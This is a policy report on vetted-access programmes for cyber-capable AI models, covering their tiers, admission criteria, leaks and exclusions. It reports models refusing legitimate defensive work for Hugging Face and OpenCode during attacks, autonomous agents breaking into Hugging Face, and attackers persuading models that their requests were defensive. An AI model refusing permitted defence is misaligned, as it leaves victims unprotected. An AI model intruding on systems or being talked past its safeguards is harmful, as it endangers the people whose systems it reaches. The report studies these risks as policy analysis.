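# Leakage, misuse and favouritism in privileged access for cyber defenders

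## What privileged defender access is

Privileged defender access is early, exclusive or less restricted use of a capability or threat information that its owner gives to selected parties so they can defend computer systems. Software companies have long given it by warning certain partners of security flaws before the public hears of them. In 2026 the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began giving it for AI models that can find software flaws and work out how to exploit those flaws. Both companies restrict this work for ordinary customers and allow more of it for those who pass vetting, which checks their identity, organisation and purpose.

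### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working means of using it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of an access programme that the company launched in April, includes an example. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls among other things. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. An exploit would be a program that makes the connection in the damaging way, and the patch was the correction that the OpenBSD maintainers issued after Anthropic reported the problem.

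A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not know about, so no patch exists for it. Once there is a patch, it protects only the machines on which someone has installed it, so the danger can last long after the flaw is discovered. Attackers can also combine flaws. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most of the world's servers run, Mythos Preview linked several vulnerabilities so that an attacker with an ordinary account could take complete control of the machine.

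Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the person means to fix it or exploit it. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use", meaning useful for both defence and attack. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a customer who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want either to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. Writing exploits also has legitimate uses, since a defender who shows that a flaw works as an attack knows to fix it before flaws that only look dangerous.

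An AI provider can see a request but seldom knows the motive behind it. Providers usually rely on a safeguard classifier, an automated filter that flags or blocks prohibited requests to a model, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop defenders. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, published by Help Net Security, describes how Anthropic measured this effect on Claude Opus 5.5. The company used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, and the model attempted each challenge five times. Under the safeguards for ordinary customers, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the settings for approved defensive teams, it blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under the settings for approved red teams, who test a system by attacking it with its owner's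 permission, it blocked none, and the model completed 34. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the challenges resemble attacks more than repairs, so the 46 blocks are a poor guide to how often the filter hinders everyday defensive work. Still, the difference between no completed attempts for ordinary customers and 34 for red teams comes entirely from the access tier, a level of permission with its own entry conditions and limits on use.

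### The argument for giving defenders the tools first

Proponents expect attackers to get equivalent tools anyway. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On this view, the first developer to build such a model has a head start that shrinks as time passes. The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one.

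Proponents also argue that defenders can use that time to protect people who have never heard of the model, because many organisations run the same few operating systems, browsers and code libraries, and one repair by the maintainer of a common program protects all who install it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Releasing the model to everybody on the same day would give up the head start, because an attacker needs one working exploit while defenders must confirm each flaw, write the patch and get it installed. Proponents think withholding the model from everybody would fail too, because hostile groups could use open models that lag slightly behind the best, steal an advanced one or build their own, and defenders would face them with older tools.

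The early results support the argument about finding flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, more than a thousand a day, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code. More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high in severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic made that extrapolation itself, and the partners counted their own findings. In a smaller review, ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency) and CERT-EU (the emergency response team for EU institutions) used several companies' models on 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers provided an outside check and confirmed 95% of the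 88 potential issues they assessed.

The case is weakest on repair. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic has not published the share of the 129,000 vulnerabilities that have been fixed. A known flaw without a patch leaves its users as exposed as before. In June, the company had already named verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. When it launched a broader effort called the Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

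OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, a Polish emergency response team, used the company's models to help identify six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented the attacks it had observed. Attackers were evidently already active, so in this case the models helped defenders respond to attacks rather than find the vulnerabilities first.

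### Promote, manage or deny

Policy researchers call the general strategy "differential access" and distinguish three approaches to it, which range from open to closed as the capability becomes more dangerous.

- *Promote access* suits capabilities of low risk. The developer spreads the tool as widely as it can, by publishing the model openly, by subsidising it or by helping particular defenders to adopt it. Some of the people who pick it up will be attackers.

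- *Manage access* suits medium risk and some higher risk. The developer checks who its customers are, sets finer permissions, and may put first those whose security work protects others, such as software suppliers. This is harder to administer and slows adoption.

- *Deny by default* is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would hand an attacker the powers of a state. Only a select few get in, under rigorous vetting and continuous monitoring, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. The developer can soften the loss to everyone else by letting researchers work in a supervised environment or by distributing a derived tool with narrower powers.

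The choice depends on the defender as well as the model. The relevant qualities are the defender's maturity, meaning its ability to use a powerful tool securely, and its criticality, meaning how much other people depend on it. An organisation can be critical without being mature. For example, a city may depend heavily on a hospital that is not ready to hold an exploit-writing model safely, in which case the developer may do better to reach the hospital through its suppliers.

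### The programmes in 2026

OpenAI moved first, on 5 February, with a managed-access programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer blocks on security work, and research teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers and gave the highest access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adjusted for security work. By then it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

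Daybreak followed on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Infosecurity Magazine explained in *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* that Trusted Access mainly serves vetted users who find and fix vulnerabilities, while Daybreak addresses vulnerabilities from the start of software development. OpenAI's customer help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, describes Trusted Access as the "governance model" for Daybreak, in effect the rules on who may use which model for what. By 11 August, OpenAI had split Daybreak into a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for offensive testing with advanced or non-public models, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In September, the company added subsidised access for essential services, announced in *Daybreak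 for Frontline Defenders*.

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak's newest model, on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A limited number of Red customers got it first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Governments are now prominent among the users. Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) lists NATO's communications agency, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

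Anthropic's Project Glasswing began on 7 April with a policy close to deny by default. The company had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Later that month the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, the version for general use. On 21 August Anthropic introduced a more limited form of access, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers of its code scanner, Claude Security, could run scans on Mythos 5 and receive findings and suggested patches, but could not prompt the model themselves.

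Alongside Glasswing the company had run a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams lighter safeguards on its less powerful models. On 6 October it merged the two under the latter name, so Glasswing no longer stands as a separate programme. As of early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access, for work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that vulnerabilities are real
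- Red Team Access, for authorised attack testing and exploit development, with up to 75 approved users per organisation
- Specialized Access, for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 approved users per organisation. Existing Glasswing members moved here.

The programme is still expanding access while tightening its security requirements. On 1 December, unwire.hk reported that Mythos 5.2 had become available to verified US public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for government work. From 15 December, even the Defense tier requires stronger login security.

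### Older forms of the same arrangement

Software vendors keep early-warning lists of selected security companies and large customers, who learn of a flaw shortly before the patch appears so that they can prepare. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) let member organisations in one sector, such as banking or energy, exchange threat information that outsiders do not see. Some companies sell intrusion tools, software for breaking into phones and computers, and say that they sell only to governments. These sales only loosely fit the definition, since the buyer wants to break in rather than keep others out, but the seller relies on the same vetting and promises about purpose.

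The disclosure embargo is the form of privileged access that AI has already begun to change. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to give the vendor time to prepare a fix. The embargo is the agreed period of secrecy before publication, when everyone who knows of the flaw has privileged information. Anthropic has allowed vendors 90 days. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting keep their seven-day limit. The company's reason is that a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. This supports the proponents' claim that the capability is spreading, but it also means that the head start is shorter than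 it looked in April. Some vendors are slow, and Anthropic still holds undisclosed reports of serious flaws that are already past the old 90-day limit.

### How reducing one harm can worsen another

Leakage occurs when privileged access, or information gained through it, reaches someone who was not approved, for instance through a stolen password or a forwarded warning. Misuse is harmful use by a person or organisation that passed vetting, such as a licensed tester who attacks a company that never hired him. Favouritism occurs when the selection process gives more weight to an applicant's size, money or political friendships than to what the applicant could protect, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

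Suppose a developer admits 50 organisations, each with an independent 1% chance per year of leaking its access. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 organisations it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The 1% is invented, but at any such rate more holders mean more risk. A developer worried about leakage will therefore stay at 50 and choose firms with strong security departments. A volunteer who maintains, alone and unpaid, a small file-compression library used by banks and hospitals has no security department, so she does not get in. Leakage is less likely as a result, but large firms have gained at her expense, and any flaw in her code stays open until somebody else finds it.

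Measures against misuse have a similar drawback. Anthropic generally requires participants in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for abuse, though it makes exceptions for some customers with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs. A defender's prompts can describe its own weak points, and a stored copy could leak. According to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, CERT-In, India's national cyber agency, gained access to Mythos months after the first Glasswing partners and has kept its trials to small datasets because officials are wary of exposing sensitive material to a model on third-party servers. Some security researchers also complained to TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the restrictions on Daybreak's Blue tier leave them at a disadvantage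 against attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

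## Who is admitted and who is left out

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whom to admit, and both start by verifying the applicant's identity. Applicants who want the model to do more must then provide more evidence.

### From application to decision

To apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a person or organisation needs a paid account. An individual shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. In an organisation, one administrator applies for everybody and supplies the legal name, address and business registration number. Every applicant describes its security work, and organisations also attest that they have certain security controls in place. These were the requirements for each tier in early December:

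| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Also authorised attack testing and writing exploits | Also authorised attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
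| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
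| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and the phishing-resistant kind uses a proof that a fake login page cannot capture. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends instead of a password, so anyone who copies it can use the account.

To get Red Team Access, a company with its own testers has to show that it runs a serious security programme. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a certificate or audit report under a recognised security standard, or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. It also has to name the testing team and its lead, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certifications,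 published research or a redacted test report. A firm that tests other companies' systems needs only one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two testers with offensive security certifications and supplies a client document from the past 12 months.

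For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic directs most such operators to the Defense tier. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service it sells. In October, Anthropic accepted these applications only for managed services, in which the company's own staff operate the model and hand the client finished work. By December, it was also accepting applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their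 own prompts are still ineligible.

OpenAI has separate routes for individuals and organisations. The form OpenAI used for organisations in August asks for the company's identity, a contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its plans for the access. The applicant then shows a government ID and gives basic information about the business. Government work has its own route, with extra terms that limit it to approved defensive missions and allow contractors to take part only in support of those missions.

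In June, before it split Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers, OpenAI described two levels of access above ordinary use. Verified defenders got the general model, GPT-5.5, with more precise safeguards for work such as code review and malware analysis. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attack testing, required stronger verification and sometimes a further approval. OpenAI told customers that a contract or purchase alone would not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

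### Published criteria and discretion

Anthropic is much more specific than OpenAI about what an applicant should submit. It lists the accreditations it accepts and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, but it gives no threshold for any of them. The last criterion will tend to favour a vendor whose product protects thousands of customers over a hospital that protects only itself.

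Both companies also leave themselves considerable room to decide who has access. Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves a broader power to suspend or end access without a refund, or to ask for more documents and assurances, whenever it thinks its safety or security requires this.

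In October, Anthropic published reasons it might refuse an organisation access. It considered whether the organisation's main business was cyber defence, whether Anthropic could confirm its identity, and whether someone might divert the capability or a government might compel the organisation to hand it over. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use. The December version of the page no longer tells applicants about these factors, though Anthropic may still apply them.

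One reason to keep some of the admission criteria vague is that an impostor could use a complete checklist to learn what to forge. But vague criteria also mean that honest applicants cannot tell whether Anthropic refused them over a missing document or a judgment about their customers, and that outsiders cannot easily detect favouritism.

Glasswing members that moved into Specialized Access needed no new approval for the models they already used, while newcomers have to show why Red Team Access is not enough. This continuity is sensible for a partner in the middle of a repair project, but it also favours organisations admitted in spring over equally good applicants in autumn.

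### Ranking defenders by maturity and criticality

The paper that distinguishes promoting, managing and denying access also proposes a way to choose defenders. Under its proposal, organisations must first have moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, some means of monitoring how staff use the model and a record of resolving incidents. Those that pass are then ranked by maturity and criticality. Signs of maturity include security certifications, outside audits, staff who understand AI and membership of an ISAC. Signs of criticality include market share, the number of users and the number of other organisations that would suffer if this one failed.

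One group of researchers gives priority to "keystone defenders", which score high on both criticality and maturity, such as Apple, Microsoft, the big cloud providers and national cyber agencies. They also prioritise critical organisations with low maturity, such as many energy operators. They rank independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and academic groups next, calling them "force multipliers" because these defenders can adopt a tool quickly and find flaws in software that everyone uses, even though no essential service depends on any one of them.

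The researchers expect force multipliers to be among the first to lose access to a model's dual-use functions if its capability or the risk of misuse rises sharply. There are many of them and they work separately, so a developer finds it hard to oversee them, and each one adds an account that somebody could steal or abuse. Removing one also appears to do little harm, partly because criticality measures the importance of an organisation, while a researcher with no customers may be examining a code library that runs inside thousands of products. The framework's proposals allow for this. One scheme would let many independent hackers generate exploits under monitoring, and another would let them work in a controlled research environment.

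Anthropic's rules allow independent researchers less than the framework does. In the framework's sample tiers, security researchers and start-ups can write a basic working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but they cannot plan an attack campaign against a named target. Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, and Help Net Security reported that individual researchers are not eligible for it. A bug bounty hunter with Defense Access can use the model to confirm a flaw but not to write the exploit.

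The criteria can favour large organisations even if no one prefers them. For example, participants must be able to secure the tool. This is reasonable, because a thief who takes over a two-person firm's account gets the same model as one who takes over a bank's. But suppose, as an invented figure, that the Red Team controls cost $60,000 a year in equipment, software and staff time. That is $800 per user for an organisation with 75 users and $30,000 per user for one with two. Some costs, such as background checks, do grow with the number of people, but most of the effort of setting up managed devices and network controls does not.

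The evidence that applicants must provide also favours large companies. Companies listed in the United States already have to write a cybersecurity section in their annual reports, and large suppliers often hold security certificates because their customers demand them. They can apply with documents they already have, while a small company without them has to buy an audit or wait until its bug bounty programme is a year old. OpenAI's terms for organisations make a customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, require it to cover third parties' claims if that use breaks the terms, and remove the usual limits on its liability. A bank can insure against or absorb the resulting losses more easily than a firm with five employees.

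### The groups left out

Independent researchers can enter only Anthropic's first tier. Anthropic has not published a reason, but the likely one is that an individual has no employer to run background checks, manage devices or answer for misuse. The limit on individuals depends partly on legal form, since a consultant who has registered a company and holds a CVE credit in its name appears to meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access. The identity check also excludes researchers who work under a pseudonym and will not show identity documents to a developer.

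Small firms have trouble with cost and evidence, and those that sell security services face another problem. In June, OpenAI allowed approved users to test systems they did not own if they had explicit authorisation, but it did not let them extend the access to customers or build it into a product. This limits how many people can use the model, but it also cuts off a common way for small businesses to get protection, since many have no security team and buy the service from a provider.

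Anthropic lists open-source maintainers among those who may apply for Defense Access, and in April OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, partly for open-source security. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) lists the first recipients as Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. All four are security companies, so a volunteer maintainer benefits from the credits only if one of them examines her code. If she applies to Anthropic, she needs a paid plan and time for the paperwork, and the tier she can reach does not permit exploit development.

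Customers that need zero data retention are mostly left out, because the developer then has no records to search for misuse. OpenAI does not grant zero retention by default, and Anthropic's exceptions cover only organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which many companies buy Claude, every customer currently needs an exemption to join, because Bedrock does not support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme normally requires. Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. In October the company expected to release it later in the autumn, but it was still not generally available in early December.

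People in countries where a developer does not sell its services cannot open the account needed to apply. Others may have an account but still be rejected because of the local legal environment, one of the factors Anthropic listed in October.

The remaining group is organisations that did not expect to need access. In July, autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the company first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for its defence, but they refused much of the work. It switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the breach. ORF Middle East, the regional arm of an Indian think tank, said that a few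 hundred organisations had been approved for the most capable American models, and argued that whoever draws up such lists cannot anticipate who will be attacked next.

### OpenCode in October 2026

OpenCode, the maker of a popular open-source coding tool, had a similar experience three months later. Attackers got into an old system belonging to OpenCode Console, a web platform where users could store API keys for other companies' AI services. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 19 October that the breach could expose keys for all three providers. OpenCode said it affected 1.4% of Console users. Some customers found unauthorised charges of more than $1,000 on their accounts, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

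In an opinion article in Mint, Yale law students Dagher and Xiao described how OpenCode used leading AI models to respond to a 48-hour attack. The models helped at first, then refused when their safety filters came on. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack, and "by pure coincidence" OpenAI accepted it during the attack. Dagher and Xiao used the case to argue for an emergency service that would give victims temporary access.

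Most of this agrees with the account of Dax Raad, OpenCode's co-founder, who wrote on 18 October that the attackers had kept going for 48 hours and that his team had to run AI agents around the clock. The models began refusing when the investigation reached code that might be malicious, as SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a South Korean report based on Axios, also explained. This failure was narrower than a general refusal to help, but it came when the team most needed to understand what the attackers had left behind. Raad said the team could investigate better once it had access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders.

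UA.News and SBS both say that OpenCode gained access later, but neither mentions that it had applied beforehand. That detail comes from the students, who were arguing for faster admission. They give no date for the application, so it is unknown how long OpenCode had waited.

The case also does not show that earlier approval would have protected the keys. The attackers came in through an old system, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether they took the keys before or after the models began refusing. Raad wrote on 19 October that the company needed to be more proactive. OpenCode also called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, meaning that the attackers wanted to train a model on the outputs of other models, but experts told TechCrunch that nobody had proved the thieves used the keys for this.

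The case shows a conflict between need and eligibility. OpenCode had just lost control of its customers' credentials, which is the kind of failure that security requirements exist to prevent. An examiner who gave great weight to security maturity might have refused it that week, when it needed the model most. Faster processing would not remove this conflict, and even with Anthropic's current two-day target for its lowest tier, a company that applied when such an attack began could get its answer only as the attack ended.

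### The case for narrow admission

Developers have a strong reason to be careful about whom they admit, since more holders mean more risk of a leak. CNA noted that attackers in recent breaches had convinced models that they were doing legitimate defensive work, so developers cannot admit someone on an unverified claim to be under attack. The tiers are meant to do roughly what Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, recommended to CNA, which is to control which capabilities each customer gets instead of simply removing the safeguards.

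Critics answer that attackers do not have to apply. In the same report Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, made much the same complaint as some researchers have about Daybreak's Blue tier. How serious this is depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best open one. Hugging Face lost time when the American models refused, but found an open model that could do the analysis. If open models are nearly as good, exclusion does defenders little harm, but keeping the restricted model from attackers also achieves little. Both the harm of exclusion and the danger of a leak are greater if the restricted model is far better.

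Admission has also widened considerably since April, when Glasswing began with about 50 members. Tarre reported that OpenAI's first list of named supporters that month had 16 organisations, seven of them large financial companies such as Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, but it also included smaller security firms such as iVerify and SpecterOps. As late as July, Anthropic let customers apply for adjusted cyber safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October, individuals with Defense Access have been able to use a Mythos model, even on the cheapest paid plan, by paying for the usage. This includes bug bounty hunters who could not use such a model at all in spring.

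Access has widened mostly in the lowest tier, where Anthropic's filters still stopped most attempts in its own test of attack-like tasks. From 15 December, that tier's stronger login rules also exclude long-lived API keys, which a large company can replace with an automated identity system more easily than a lone maintainer can. More people can now get in, but a substantial amount of work is still open only to organisations.

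No public figures show how many applicants either company has approved or refused, or how long they waited, so it is not possible to measure how the rules work in practice. Anthropic's targets are promises about speed, and its remark that Red Team reviews are taking longer shows only that demand is high. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but not how many had applied. The only individual waiting time on record comes from Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's account of being blocked by Claude. Helton says Anthropic approved him a few days after he registered, but he was evidently someone the company could verify, and people it refused are less likely to publish accounts. Refusal rates by size of organisation and by country would be the most direct test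 of whether the criteria favour large firms as much as their wording suggests.

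## How access and findings leak

Three things can leak to outsiders from a privileged access programme: use of the model, knowledge of vulnerabilities that others found with it, and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The model's owner can reverse some of these leaks much more easily than others.

| What leaks | What the outsider gains | What the owner can still do | What it cannot recover |
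|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Whatever the model will do until someone closes the account | Close the account, replace its keys, check the logs | Anything the outsider learned in the meantime |
| Vulnerabilities found with it | Flaws to attack before users install a patch | Release the patch early and warn users | The secrecy, and any system that attackers entered first |
| The weights | A private copy with no filter and no log | Take legal action, if it can identify the thief | Control over that copy and every copy of it |

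Leaked access can lead to leaked findings. A group that spends two weeks using a model built to find flaws can leave with a list of them, and will still have it after the provider closes the account. If the provider kept the prompts and outputs, it can see which flaws the group found and report them to the vendors, but it can't do this if the account had zero data retention.

Losing the weights is the worst kind of leak because the developer's safety measures depend on the developer running the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this point about published weights. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The same would be true of stolen weights, though fewer people would have them at first. None of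 the cases below involves stolen weights.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since (summarised in Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Fortune (2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that they still had access.

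The group gained access through Anthropic's suppliers. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models, also helped. Anthropic had not admitted either company as a defender, so the leak would have happened even if every Glasswing member had followed the rules.

Anthropic partly confirmed this, telling CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had detected no breach beyond that environment. Bloomberg had documents and a source, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account. Outsiders therefore very likely used the model.

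It is less certain what the group used the model for. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. That claim appears to come from the group's side, and people who have broken into a restricted system have good reason to call their behaviour harmless. Still, no one has publicly linked the group to an attack.

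The group's two weeks of access are more worrying. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the group from journalists, although it may have known earlier. If the group's prompts about websites did not stand out in the logs, a careful attacker's might not have either, because approved customers were asking the same model to find vulnerabilities at the time.

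### The resale of AI accounts

Criminals also trade in ordinary AI accounts. In a December 2024 lawsuit, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to reach the OpenAI models it hosts, and of selling that access along with instructions for making images that the safeguards should have blocked. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A year later, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly with the help of services that resell access. Microsoft and Anthropic are the alleged victims in these cases, but they also have the records that would show the misuse.

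These cases concern accounts with the normal safeguards. A vetted account would presumably be worth more to a buyer, since the filter blocks less of what an attacker wants. The theft at OpenCode in October shows how such an account could reach the market even if its owner is honest, because a customer who stores a key on another company's platform also depends on that company's security. Replacing keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires, limits how long a thief can use one but does not prevent theft.

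### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which is older than the AI programmes, gives security software companies early warnings. Partners have leaked information from it at least once.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code exploiting the flaw was on a Chinese website, and the researcher who had found the flaw recognised his own work in the code. Microsoft said the code appeared to match what it had given its partners. In May it publicly expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from the partner programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft has not published its full evidence.

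The 2025 leak is still only suspected. In May, a researcher won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for demonstrating an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, and he disclosed the flaw responsibly. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reported that attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP partners had received the details. Microsoft's first patch, released that month, did not fully stop the attacks. Microsoft blamed two groups linked to the Chinese state and a third based in China, and Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from the programme had helped them. The victims included dozens of government agencies and companies, according to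 FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank.

The timing suggests a leak from a partner, but there are other explanations. The contest made it public that a working attack on SharePoint existed, which was a strong hint about where to look, and an attacker could have found the same flaw independently. The details could also have leaked from someone other than a partner, since the researcher, the contest organisers and Microsoft all had them before July.

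Microsoft limited access without waiting for proof. Its spokesman David Cuddy told Bloomberg Tax (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025) that the limits applied to members in countries where they must report vulnerabilities to their governments, which would include China. These members kept some access, although FDD's title suggests a complete break. They still receive a general written description of each flaw, but no longer receive code that demonstrates it (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

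This rule responds to a kind of leak that vetting cannot detect. A member can be honest, have excellent security and obey the law, and its government will still learn of the flaw. The rule also leaves a Chinese company that had no part in any leak with less information for protecting its own customers, some of whom run SharePoint too.

### Exploits and member lists

Leaked exploits can be harder to deal with than leaked warnings, because the owner of an exploit may not want anyone to fix the flaw it uses. Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that made hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker that openly supplies the Russian government, for a promised sum of millions of dollars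 in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

The guilty plea makes this the best-proven case of the group. It is also the least reassuring about vetting, because Williams was a senior manager at a secretive business and had been approved for secret work. L3Harris could have reduced the damage by telling the software's makers about the flaws, but the patches would also have broken the tools it sold to its customers. A defender whose vulnerability report leaks does not face this conflict.

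The leak from InfraGard was less technical. InfraGard is a partnership through which the FBI shares threat information with people who run banks, power companies and other essential services. In December 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a hacker had joined by applying in the name of a real chief executive at a financial company, and was offering contact details of more than 80,000 members for $50,000. The FBI acknowledged a potential false account and said it was looking into it. Because the FBI had approved an impostor's application, this was a leak rather than misuse by an approved member.

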